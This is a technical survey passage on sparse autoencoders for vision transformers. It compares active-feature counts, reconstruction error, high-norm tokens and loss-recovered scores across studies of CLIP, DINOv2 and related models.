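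Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to study MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding a few learned tokens. Across 11 datasets, the features most active for each class were mostly the same before and after adaptation. They conclude that MaPLe mainly connects existing features to the right classes. The clearest exception was EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where about four features per class became highly active only after adaptation. They analysed both models with a dictionary trained on the original CLIP, so any features that adaptation added could have ended up in the reconstruction error. This is less of a worry because an SAE trained on the adapted model gave consistent results when they switched its features on and off.

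The patches where a feature is active aren't always the ones that cause it to activate, as the "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 showed. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found the same problem in CLIP. They used attribution methods to estimate which parts of the input drive a feature, and the resulting map often differed from the activation map. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose. Inserting the patches chosen by attribution into an image restored the feature better than inserting the patches where it had been most active.

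Training a dictionary on all tokens doesn't necessarily produce separate features for each kind of token. Fel and colleagues measured how evenly each feature in their DINOv2 dictionary spreads its activity over the token positions. Most features weren't specific to any token type, but a sizeable minority were, including the register-only features.

### How many features each token uses

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) counted active features in CLIP-B/32, which divides an image into 49 patches. Each patch had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2. Patches near the centre of the image had more active features than those at the edges, and this pattern lasted through the final layer.

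*A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a release of eight TopK SAEs for a larger CLIP model, also found a difference between central patches and the rest. These SAEs keep 32 features for every token, so the difference appears in the reconstruction error, which was larger for central patches. This is probably because people usually photograph things in the middle of the frame, although the researchers present this only as a preliminary finding. If they're right, a TopK SAE loses the most information where the main object is.

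The class token behaves differently from image patches. Joseph and colleagues report that it has few active features in early layers and that the number rises sharply around layers 6 and 7. The evaluation tables in their Prisma paper show a more gradual increase. The table below gives the average number of features active on the class token in SAEs trained on all tokens, and the percentage of features that are live (not dead) in SAEs trained on only one kind of token.

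| Layer | Active on class token | Live, class-token SAE (L1) | Live, class-token SAE (TopK, k = 64) | Live, patch SAE (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4.3% | 46.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 27 | 2.8% | 4.9% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 78 | 4.5% | 5.2% | 100% |
| 4 | 157 | 15.8% | 6.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 229 | 16.8% | 21.9% | 100% |
| 6 | 321 | 29.5% | 28.8% | 100% |
| 7 | 494 | 51.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
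| 8 | 791 | 82.1% | 93.8% | 92.4% |
| 9 | 1,053 | 93.7% | 98.9% | 85.4% |
| 10 | 1,010 | 100% | 94.6% | 100% |
| 11 | 1,189 | 100% | 98.0% | 55.7% |

The number of features active on the class token rises from layer 3 to layer 9 without a jump at layer 6 or 7. The count at layer 2 is unusually low, partly because its SAE had a heavier L1 penalty than the others. The share of live features also rises with depth, as the class token collects information from the patches. At layer 2, only about 1,250 of the L1-trained SAE's 49,152 features are live.

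*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison on another vision transformer, because its class-token SAEs were trained with the same settings at every depth. The share of live features rose from 0.07% after block 3 to 0.15%, 0.79%, 11.3% and finally 14.1% after block 11. The SAEs could use 128 features per token on average, but after blocks 3 and 5 they needed only 16 and 31 for an almost perfect reconstruction.

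For patches, Joseph and colleagues describe the opposite trend, with fewer live features in later layers as information moves to the class token. The evidence for this is weaker, because the share of live features falls at layers 8, 9 and 11 but is 100% at layer 10 and only 45% at layer 1. The L1 penalties also range from $10^{-12}$ at layer 0 to $10^{-4}$ at layer 10, so some of these differences may come from how the autoencoders were trained rather than from CLIP.

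### Do patches need more features than words?

Joseph and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the gap between CLIP and GPT-2: images may be denser in information than text, an image has far fewer tokens than a long text, patches and class tokens have different statistics, and training methods developed for language may not suit vision.

The argument about token numbers doesn't fairly compare sparsity per token, because an SAE reconstructs one token at a time. The argument divides 500 active features per patch by 20, since GPT-2 can take 1,024 tokens and CLIP-B/32 has only about 50 per image. The result is 25, well within GPT-2's range. In effect, this compares the total for an image, $50 \times 500 = 25{,}000$, with the total for a text of maximum length. If GPT-2 read a text of only 50 tokens, nobody would expect each token to need 20 times as many features.

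A more plausible explanation is that a square of 32 × 32 pixels contains more than a fragment of a word does. If so, smaller patches should use fewer features. In CLIP-B/16, where each patch has a quarter of the area, Lim and colleagues found averages between 149 and 299 features per token, depending on the layer. These averages are lower, as expected, but the SAEs also differed in training settings such as the L1 penalty.

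Joseph and colleagues make a similar adjustment for a class-token SAE on the Kandinsky image encoder. The SAE has 122,631 active features per image, which they divide by the number of patches to get 479 per patch, then scale to the length of a GPT-2 text to get about 120. This adjustment is harder to justify because all of those features are active on a single token.

The evidence for a difference between token types is stronger. Lim and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer with the same settings, and the average L0 was 25 for the class token alone and 149 for all tokens. The L1 penalty complicates this comparison. It switches off any feature whose contribution to the reconstruction is too weak to outweigh the penalty, so it removes more features from tokens that vary less.

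The choice of penalty probably explains much of the gap with language. In one set of SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on the output of CLIP's first feed-forward network, a tenfold increase in the penalty cut the average L0 from 598 to 57 but lowered explained variance only from 98.7% to 89.2%. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP patches with about 30 active features per token, and these still explained 82% to 90% of the variance. So patches don't need hundreds of features for a fairly accurate reconstruction. They may need more active features before each feature has a single meaning, since Joseph and colleagues still found features with several meanings at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$. To show that images are denser than text, researchers would have to compare the two at equal reconstruction quality, over a range of L0 values.

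### High-norm tokens and registers

Some patch tokens don't mainly describe their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied high-norm patch tokens, whose vectors are unusually long. These tokens tend to appear in uninformative parts of the background and make up about 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2. A linear classifier given just one high-norm token identifies the image's subject much more accurately than one given an ordinary patch token. However, a patch's position and pixels are harder to recover from a high-norm token than from an ordinary one.

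Darcet and colleagues propose that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. As a remedy, they add registers, extra learned tokens that the model can use for this purpose and that researchers discard at the output. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors to a small set of neurons and showed that adding registers to a trained model at test time works about as well as training with them.

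High-norm tokens can mislead anyone reading a patch SAE's maps, because a feature that is active on a patch of empty sky may have nothing to do with sky. In the SAEs of Ro and colleagues, CLIP's high-norm tokens also activate only 13 to 16 features each, about half the average, and their large norms distort error figures averaged over all tokens. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) uses separate SAEs for register tokens, high-norm tokens and ordinary patches.

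### Separating local from global features

Ro and colleagues wanted to sort features by information scope, their term for whether a feature depends on a small area or on the wider image. A label such as "dog" isn't enough to determine the scope, because a feature with that label could respond to a whole dog or only to fur.

Their test uses two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their position embeddings and some of their surroundings differ. If a feature depends on local content, it should stay on the same content in both crops. For each feature, Ro and colleagues take the five images that activate it most and compute its activation map on the shared patches of each crop. They scale each map to sum to one, then calculate the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least amount of activation times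 distance needed to turn one map into the other. With $p$ patches along each side of a crop and $M_1^{(m)}$ and $M_2^{(m)}$ for the two scaled maps of image $m$, the Contextual Dependency Score is

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5\,(p-1)\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

For CLIP-B/16, $p = 14$ and the divisor for each image is about 18.4 patches. A feature whose activation doesn't move scores 0. If all its activation moves five patches sideways, it scores $5/18.4 = 0.27$, and if only half does, it scores 0.14. Ro and colleagues set the threshold for this model at 0.14, between a large peak of stable features and several smaller peaks of unstable ones. They count 7,247 of its 24,576 features as high-CDS, or global.

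The high-CDS features were closely linked to high-norm tokens. In CLIP-B/16, their average activation was 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on other patches. The positions of the high-norm tokens also changed a lot when the crop shifted by a single patch, which suggests that context, rather than the content of the patch, determines which tokens have a high norm.

Ro and colleagues tested what the two groups do by subtracting each group's contribution from the patch tokens and training new linear probes on what remained. The table shows, as percentages, classification accuracy on ImageNet and segmentation quality on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. Segmentation quality is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

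| Model | Task | Original | Without high-CDS features | Without low-CDS features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | Classification | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Classification | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336-pixel images | Classification | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Segmentation | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Segmentation | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336-pixel images | Segmentation | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

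Segmentation depends heavily on the low-CDS features and hardly at all on the high-CDS ones. The same was true of DINOv2 and two other vision transformers. Depth estimation also got worse without the low-CDS features. The classification results are less clear, since removing either group improved accuracy for the model that uses 336-pixel images.

The low-CDS group is much larger, however, and accounts for most of the activation on ordinary patches, so removing it would probably do more damage whatever it contained. Removing a random group of similar total strength would have been a useful control. Both edited versions also keep the full reconstruction error, which may account for some of the segmentation quality that remains without the low-CDS features. The experiment can't separate the error's contribution from that of the high-CDS features.

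The score also measures how stable a feature's location is, which isn't quite the same as its scope. A feature for the overall style of a photograph could be evenly active everywhere in both crops and score close to 0, despite being global. A detector for one fixed position in the frame would move by one patch diagonally relative to the content, score $1/13 \approx 0.08$ in CLIP-B/16, and so count as local, alongside detectors for fur or feathers. The low-CDS group can therefore include features for position as well as texture.

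### Tracing a class-token feature back to patches

Gu and colleagues connect the two kinds of dictionary with gradients. They trained one SAE on DINOv3's class token after the final layer and another on its patch tokens one layer earlier. For a class-token feature with strength $y$, they compute the gradient $g_p = \partial y / \partial x_p$, which gives the effect of a small change in patch token $x_p$. They keep the smallest set of patches $\mathcal{P}$ that accounts for 80% of the total gradient length. With $f_{p,k}$ for the strength of patch feature $k$ on patch $p$ and $d_k$ for its direction, the feature's attribution score is

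$$\sigma_k = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \big| f_{p,k}\,(g_p \cdot d_k) \big|$$

A patch feature gets a high attribution score only if it is active in the image and points in a direction that affects the class-token feature. When Gu and colleagues ranked patch features by the gradient term alone, 96% of the top 128 were inactive on all the selected patches. For one class-token feature, the patch feature with the second-highest attribution score was very active but ranked only 146th by the gradient term.

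They checked the scores by changing patch features and measuring how much the class-token feature moved. Changing the top-scoring features moved it by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for randomly chosen active features and 0.01 for the lowest-scoring ones. The top-scoring features are usually stronger, so the edits to them were larger, but their effect relative to edit size was still roughly eight to ten times that of the random features.

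In all three decompositions that Gu and colleagues illustrate, the same "Elsewhere" feature has the highest score among the patch features. Other patch features respond to properties such as colour and shape. A class-token feature that looks like a single concept can therefore depend on both local details and a signal spread over the background.

The attribution covers only one layer of the network. Like the importance scores for DINOv2's features, it also leaves out the reconstruction error. The missing term is $g_p \cdot e_p$, where $e_p$ is the patch SAE's error on patch $p$. Researchers could calculate this term from the same gradients, and it would measure how sensitive the class-token feature is to what the patch dictionary missed.

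## How much of the activation variance is left unexplained?

Published figures for the share of variance that vision SAEs leave unexplained range from about 1% to more than 40%. Some of this range comes from real differences between models and dictionaries. Much of the rest depends on which tokens, layers and images researchers average over. One very strong direction in the activations can also make a mediocre reconstruction look almost perfect.

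The table below covers SAEs that use TopK or BatchTopK. The "Dictionary" column gives the number of features divided by the length of the activation vector, so 64× means 49,152 features for CLIP-B/32, whose activations have 768 numbers. Layer numbers start at 0, and S, B, L and G stand for the Small, Base, Large and Giant model sizes.

Joseph and colleagues trained the SAEs in the first row, and those in the second are from their Prisma toolkit. The twelve rows with a 32× dictionary are from Ro and colleagues, who used the same settings for CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3 (a ViT trained on labelled images). The dictionary with eight active features is by Fel and colleagues. The SAEs in the last two rows are from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026).

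| Model | Tokens | Layer | Dictionary | Active features | FVU | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | all | 1 to 11 | 64× | 64 | 0.17 to 0.32 | 0.78 to 0.91 |
| CLIP-B/32 | class | 0 to 11 | 64× | 64 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| CLIP-B/16 | patches | 11 | 32× | 30.2 | 0.099 | 0.923 |
| CLIP-L/14 | patches | 23 | 32× | 29.3 | 0.176 | 0.873 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336-pixel images | patches | 23 | 32× | 29.7 | 0.115 | 0.913 |
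| DINOv2-B | patches | 10 | 32× | 29.4 | 0.039 | 0.911 |
| DINOv2-L | patches | 22 | 32× | 30.4 | 0.115 | 0.917 |
| DINOv2-G | patches | 39 | 32× | 30.7 | 0.062 | 0.912 |
| DeiT3-S | patches | 9 | 32× | 32.1 | 0.123 | 0.941 |
| DeiT3-B | patches | 8 | 32× | 32.3 | 0.215 | 0.900 |
| DeiT3-L | patches | 17 | 32× | 31.5 | 0.170 | 0.930 |
| SigLIP 2-B | patches | 11 | 32× | 30.0 | 0.030 | 0.948 |
| SigLIP 2-L | patches | 23 | 32× | 29.6 | 0.042 | 0.925 |
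| SigLIP 2-G | patches | 26 | 32× | 30.1 | 0.116 | 0.918 |
| DINOv2-B with registers | all | – | 42× | 8 | under 0.12 | – |
| DINOv2-B | patches | 8 | 8× | 32 | 0.013 | – |
| DINOv2-B with registers | patches | 8 | 8× | 32 | 0.428 | – |

### Which figures are comparable

The two CLIP-B/32 rows are the easiest to compare because they have the same model, dictionary size and number of active features. The class-token SAE has a lower error at every layer the two rows share. At layer 2, the SAE for all tokens leaves 32% of the variance unexplained, and the class-token SAE leaves 4%. By layer 9, the figures are 17% and 15%. The narrowing gap is consistent with the class token gradually collecting information from the patches.

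Ro and colleagues used the same training recipe throughout, but the layers they studied range from about three-quarters of the way through a network to its end. The error doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. For DINOv2, the fraction of variance unexplained is 0.039 for the Base model, 0.115 for Large and 0.062 for Giant.

Comparisons between papers are less reliable. At the last layer of CLIP-B/32, the SAE with 64 active features leaves 22% of the variance unexplained. At the last layer of CLIP-B/16, an SAE with 30 active features and a dictionary half the size leaves only 10% unexplained. CLIP-B/16's smaller patches may contain less to describe. Ro and colleagues also left out the class token and used BatchTopK, which can assign more features to difficult patches, and they may have trained their SAEs better. The two figures don't show which of these differences matters most.

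The L1-trained SAEs in Prisma look far more accurate than anything in the CLIP rows above. On image patches they explain 99% of the variance at eleven of the twelve layers, but they need between about 760 and 1,010 active features to do it. At layer 10 the SAE explains only 72%, because Joseph and colleagues used a much heavier L1 penalty there, which left only 89 features active. Reporting the explained variance without the L0 would make layer 10 seem unusually hard to describe.

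Some published figures, such as the residual replacement model's threshold of 0.15, divide the error by squared length instead of variance, so they aren't FVUs.

DINOv2-B appears four times in the table, with errors from 0.013 to 0.428. Two of these results are for the version with registers, where the dictionary with eight active features leaves much less error than the one with 32. The training data probably explains much of this difference. Fel and colleagues trained the first dictionary on 1.4 million ImageNet images and gave it 32,000 features. Delisle and Tan trained the second on 512 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small photographs, and gave it 6,144 features. The gap between 0.013 and 0.428 needs another explanation, because Delisle and Tan used the same images and training settings for both.

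### More active features and larger dictionaries

For a given model and training method, the error falls as more features become active. Joseph and colleagues trained L1 SAEs with different penalties $\lambda$ on the outputs of CLIP-B/32's feed-forward networks. Each cell below gives the average number of active features, followed by the FVU.

| Layer | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.00008 | λ = 0.00005 | λ = 0.00001 |
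|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57; 0.108 | 85; 0.090 | 160; 0.057 | 598; 0.013 |
| 1 | 250; 0.183 | 330; 0.149 | 593; 0.093 | 1,479; 0.016 |
| 3 | 417; 0.223 | 573; 0.177 | 973; 0.114 | 1,978; 0.018 |
| 5 | 368; 0.232 | 507; 0.190 | 930; 0.118 | 1,841; 0.017 |

Each further feature removes less error than the one before. At layer 0, going from 57 to 160 active features removes 5.1 percentage points of error, and the next 438 features remove only 4.4. The number of features needed also depends heavily on the layer. At layer 0, 57 features leave 11% of the variance unexplained, while reaching 12% at layer 5 takes about 930 features, more than the 768 numbers in the activation itself.

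These trade-offs depend on the training method. At the last layer of CLIP-B/32, Prisma's L1-trained class-token SAE explains 65% of the variance with 386 active features, while the TopK version explains 84% with 64. The L1 penalty was only $10^{-8}$, so shrinkage is unlikely to account for the difference, and the L1 version probably trained less well.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) studied why different models represent the same data in similar ways. They trained TopK SAEs on 30 sets of embeddings, varying both the number of active features and the dictionary size. Each embedding is a single vector for a whole image or text, scaled to length one. The table gives some of their residuals for COCO, a dataset of photographs with written captions, and CC3M, whose captions come from the descriptions that websites attach to images.

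| Embeddings | COCO, 8,192 features, k = 32 | COCO, 16,384 features, k = 32 | COCO, 16,384, k = 64 | COCO, 16,384, k = 128 | CC3M, 16,384, k = 32 | CC3M, 16,384, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2-B images | 0.341 | 0.319 | 0.262 | 0.222 | 0.339 | 0.247 |
| SigLIP 2-B texts | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.147 | 0.289 | 0.228 |
| SigLIP 2-L images | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.264 | 0.226 | 0.346 | 0.253 |
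| SigLIP 2-L texts | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.182 | 0.159 | 0.321 | 0.255 |
| CLIP-B/32 images | 0.330 | 0.305 | 0.250 | 0.207 | 0.338 | 0.234 |
| CLIP-B/32 texts | 0.195 | 0.183 | 0.156 | 0.131 | 0.291 | 0.218 |
| DINOv2-B images | 0.392 | 0.355 | 0.314 | 0.268 | 0.404 | 0.312 |

Doubling the dictionary lowers the residual less than doubling the number of active features does. For SigLIP 2-B images on COCO, the larger dictionary cuts the residual by 6%, and going from 32 to 64 active features cuts it by another 18%. For DINOv2-B, the two reductions are closer, at 9% and 12%.

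SigLIP 2 images leave larger residuals than SigLIP 2 texts in every comparison except the Large model on CC3M with 128 active features. The choice of dataset affects the text residuals much more than the image residuals. From COCO to CC3M at $k = 32$, the residual for SigLIP 2-B rises from 0.319 to 0.339 for images and from 0.196 to 0.289 for texts. The large gap on COCO may therefore be due more to its short, similar captions than to any general difficulty in describing images sparsely.

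The tables list these numbers as residuals, which could mean either the length of the error or its squared length. For SigLIP 2-B images at $k = 32$, the residual is 0.319. If that is a length, the error has 10% of the embedding's squared length, but if it is already squared, the share is 32%.

The feature strengths that Bangachev and colleagues report make lengths more likely. If the dictionary directions have length one and are nearly at right angles, each extra feature lowers the squared error by about the square of its own strength. For SigLIP 2-B texts on COCO, 95% of the active strengths are above 0.023 at $k = 32$ and above 0.014 at $k = 64$, so the 32 extra features should mostly have strengths between these two values. If the residuals are lengths, the squared error falls from 0.0382 to 0.0284, which requires a typical strength of

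$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0382 - 0.0284}{32}} \approx 0.0175$$

That is within the expected range. If the residuals are already squared, the same calculation gives 0.029, which would make the extra features stronger than the weakest ones that were already active. This check is rough because each value of $k$ has a separately trained dictionary.

Even after squaring, these numbers aren't FVUs, because they compare the error with the embedding's full squared length, including any component all the embeddings share. The SAE can reproduce a shared component with its constant vector, without using any features. Some of the difference between images and texts could come from a larger shared component in the text embeddings.

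### How one direction can hide the error

Suppose that activations vary far more along one direction than along any other. Let $v$ be a vector of length one in this dominant direction. The reconstruction error $e$ then has a part along $v$ and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up:

$$\|e\|^2 = (v \cdot e)^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2$$

The same is true of an activation's deviation from the mean. Let $V_{\text{dom}}$ be the variance along $v$ and $V_{\text{rest}}$ the variance in all other directions together, and let $E_{\text{dom}}$ and $E_{\text{rest}}$ be the average squared errors in the same two parts. The dominant direction's share of the variance is $w = V_{\text{dom}}/(V_{\text{dom}} + V_{\text{rest}})$, and

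$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_{\text{dom}} + E_{\text{rest}}}{V_{\text{dom}} + V_{\text{rest}}} = w\,\frac{E_{\text{dom}}}{V_{\text{dom}}} + (1-w)\,\frac{E_{\text{rest}}}{V_{\text{rest}}}$$

The two fractions on the right are the FVUs of the two parts, which gives the formula that Delisle and Tan use:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

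If the dominant direction accounts for 90% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, but misses 30% of the variance in the other directions, the unexplained fraction is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$. A paper would report that the SAE explains 97% of the variance. If the dominant direction only reflects the model's internal computation, and the other directions carry information about textures and positions, the 3% is a poor measure of how well the features capture an image.

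Dividing the reported FVU by $1 - w$ undoes the effect, as long as the error along the dominant direction is negligible. Delisle and Tan took $v$ to be the first principal component, the direction with the most variance. They made most of their measurements on language models, where the error along this direction was less than 0.3% of the total error. In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

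Delisle and Tan also tested DINOv2-B. A dominant direction usually comes from a few very long activation vectors, which in a vision transformer are the high-norm tokens. They therefore compared the standard model with a version trained with registers and with two versions that received a register at test time. For the test-time versions, they redirected either 2 or 50 of the neurons that produce high-norm tokens to the register.

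| Version of DINOv2-B | Longest patch vector ÷ median | Dominant direction's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.2 | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Test-time register, 2 neurons | 18.6 | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Test-time register, 50 neurons | 2.3 | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained with registers | 1.7 | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

The standard model's SAEs seem to explain 98.7% of the variance, but they miss 34% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Redirecting two neurons makes the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) more than six times as large, although the error outside the dominant direction barely changes. A patch vector 57 times as long as the median has more than 3,000 times the median's squared length, so a few such patches can account for nearly all the variance.

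In DINOv2-B, the dominant direction mostly makes the error look smaller and does little to cause it. Delisle and Tan removed this direction from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. The FVU outside the dominant direction fell only from 0.343 to 0.333. When they did the same with a random direction, it was 0.344. In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, removing the dominant direction in this way cut the error outside it by a third, because the SAE no longer had to use features to reconstruct that direction.

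The formula is exact, but the numbers for DINOv2-B may not generalise. An SAE with a larger dictionary and more than 512 training images would probably miss less than 34% of the remaining variance. CIFAR-100 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so they look blurry when enlarged. High-norm tokens tend to appear on uninformative patches, and blurry images may produce more of them than ordinary photographs do. The dominant direction's share could therefore be lower than 96% on ordinary photographs.

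Preprocessing can remove most of the distortion. For one GPT-2 dictionary, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original activations. The ratio fell to 1.03 after they centred each activation and scaled it to length one. Scaling gives every token the same weight, regardless of its vector's original length. Stevens and colleagues scale their activations in this way, so their error figures should be less distorted.

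Long activation vectors can also make an SAE look worse than it is. The Qwen Scope SAEs, built for a language model, were trained without unusually long activations. When Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs on all tokens, its FVU was 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the mean. When they dropped the longest 0.8% of activations, the FVU fell to 0.24.

### Why DINOv2-B's 3.9% is probably too low

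For DINOv2-B, Ro and colleagues report an FVU of 0.039 and an average cosine similarity of 0.911. These two figures can't both describe a typical patch. If the angle between an activation and its reconstruction is $\theta$, the SAE misses at least $1 - \cos^2\theta$ of the activation's squared length. For cosines between 0 and 1,

$$1 - \cos^2\theta \;\ge\; 1 - \cos\theta$$

Averaged over all patches, the SAE therefore misses at least $1 - 0.911 = 8.9\%$ of a patch's squared length. If every patch vector had the same length, the FVU would also be at least 0.089, because the variance can't be larger than the average squared length. The reported FVU is less than half of that. The patches with the smallest relative errors must therefore have the longest vectors, which count most in the FVU.

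The high-norm tokens are the obvious candidates. Ro and colleagues measured them separately and found an FVU of 0.001 and a cosine of 0.999, with only about seven active features per token. As an illustration, suppose that 2% of the patches have vectors ten times as long as the others. Ignoring the mean, they supply

$$\frac{0.02 \times 100}{0.02 \times 100 + 0.98 \times 1} \approx 67\%$$

of the total squared length. If the SAE misses 0.1% of these patches and 12% of the ordinary ones, the total error is $0.67 \times 0.001 + 0.33 \times 0.12 \approx 0.04$, close to the reported figure. These inputs are invented, but they show how an FVU of 4% can coexist with an error of 12% on nearly every patch.

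Of the other eleven encoders, three also have an FVU below one minus the cosine: DINOv2-G (0.062 against 0.088), SigLIP 2-B (0.030 against 0.052) and SigLIP 2-L (0.042 against 0.075). These three and DINOv2-B have the four lowest FVUs in the study, so the results that look best are the ones in which long vectors have demonstrably lowered the FVU. Long vectors may also have lowered it somewhat in the other eight, since high-norm tokens have a lower FVU than the full set of patches in all twelve encoders.

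A dominant direction of the kind Delisle and Tan describe may explain DINOv2-B's low figure, but the evidence is indirect. They found one in the same model, but two layers earlier and on different images, and Ro and colleagues don't report how the variance is distributed over directions. The cosine alone suggests that the SAE misses between 9% and 17% of an average patch's squared length, even if each reconstruction is rescaled to fit as well as possible. The share of the variance missed could be higher still, because some of the patch's squared length comes from the mean. Calculating the FVU on the ordinary patches alone would give a direct answer.

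## How much does the unexplained part matter to the model's output?

The fraction of variance unexplained doesn't measure how much the error affects the model's output, because later layers may depend on some directions and not others. In the earlier toy example, the activation was $(2, 2, 1)$ and the error with one active feature was $(0.32, -0.24, 1)$. If the next layer only takes the dot product with $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the result is 2.8 for both the activation and the approximation, so the error makes no difference. If the next layer uses only the third coordinate, the same error changes the value it uses from 1 to 0.

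Researchers measure the effect with a substitution test. They run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation with the SAE's approximation, run the remaining layers as usual and record the loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$. They compare this with the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{clean}}$, and with the loss when the activation is set to zero, $L_{\text{zero}}$. The usual summary is the loss recovered:

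$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

A score of 100% means the substitution does no harm on average, and 0% means it does as much harm as deleting the activation. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats recovered performance as the main measure of reconstruction quality and explained variance as secondary, because explained variance doesn't measure the error's downstream effects.

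### What a score of 90% can hide

Joseph and colleagues ran this test on SAEs for the outputs of CLIP-B/32's feed-forward networks. The zero run therefore deletes what one feed-forward network adds and leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. These are the results for the SAEs with the heaviest L1 penalty in the table:

| Layer | Clean loss | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Rise caused by SAE | Loss recovered |
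|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.412 | 3.501 | 4.339 | 0.089 | 90.4% |
| 1 | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 1.107 | 91.4% |
| 2 | 3.411 | 3.541 | 6.176 | 0.130 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 3.415 | 3.497 | 4.581 | 0.082 | 92.9% |
| 4 | 3.409 | 3.481 | 4.789 | 0.072 | 94.8% |
| 5 | 3.409 | 3.470 | 5.142 | 0.061 | 96.5% |

For layers 0 and 1, the calculations are

$$\frac{4.339 - 3.501}{4.339 - 3.412} = \frac{0.838}{0.927} \approx 90\%, \qquad \frac{16.305 - 4.521}{16.305 - 3.414} = \frac{11.784}{12.891} \approx 91\%$$

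Layer 1 has the slightly better score, although its SAE raises the loss more than twelve times as much. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A rise of 0.089 lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability by about 9%, while layer 1's rise of 1.107 cuts it by two-thirds.

The scores are similar because deleting the layer 1 output is so destructive. A model that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.908$. A loss of 16.305 means that the damaged model is confidently wrong, so even a poor reconstruction can score well by comparison. If these losses are for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, we could use even guessing as the baseline instead of zeros. The score for layer 0 would then be 97%, and the score for layer 1 would fall to 68%. We could also replace the activation with its dataset mean, which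 keeps the constant component that later layers were trained with.

The table also shows that unexplained variance poorly predicts how much the loss rises. The SAEs at layers 1 and 2 both leave 18% of the variance unexplained, but the loss rises 8.5 times as much at layer 1. Lowering the L1 penalty tenfold at layer 1 cuts the rise to 0.062, but increases the number of active features per token from 250 to about 1,480. So a less sparse dictionary could supply most of what the later layers were missing.

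An SAE can also easily get a high score when the activation contains little information. Olson and colleagues found that DINOv2's class tokens in the early layers are very easy to reconstruct with few active features, but that a classifier can't get useful information from them. An SAE could reconstruct such a token almost perfectly without capturing anything about the image, because the information about the image is still in the patch tokens at that stage.

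### A test with almost nothing to detect

Joseph and colleagues report that their TopK SAEs on the residual stream recover 100.0% of the loss at all eleven layers they list, even though the SAEs leave between 17% and 32% of the variance unexplained. Taken at face value, this means the unexplained part doesn't matter at all to CLIP's output.

The clean loss behind this score is oddly high, though. It is 6.762, while the zero run's loss is 6.908, the same as assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes. A loss of 6.762 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.116% for the correct class, barely above the uniform 0.1%. CLIP classifies most ImageNet images correctly, so its predictions shouldn't be this close to uniform.

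The likely cause is a missing scale factor. To classify an image, CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and a text vector for each class. Before the softmax turns these similarities into probabilities, CLIP multiplies them by a learned factor (the inverse of the "temperature"), which is about 100 in the released models. Suppose the correct class has a similarity of 0.300 and the other 999 all have 0.154. With a factor $s$, the loss is

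$$L = \ln\left(1 + 999\,e^{-0.146\,s}\right)$$

With $s = 1$ this gives 6.762, equal to the clean loss in the table, and with $s = 100$ it gives about 0.0005. Real wrong classes don't all have the same similarity, but the example shows that ordinary cosine differences produce almost uniform predictions without the factor. The class ranking is the same either way, so accuracy would not reveal the problem.

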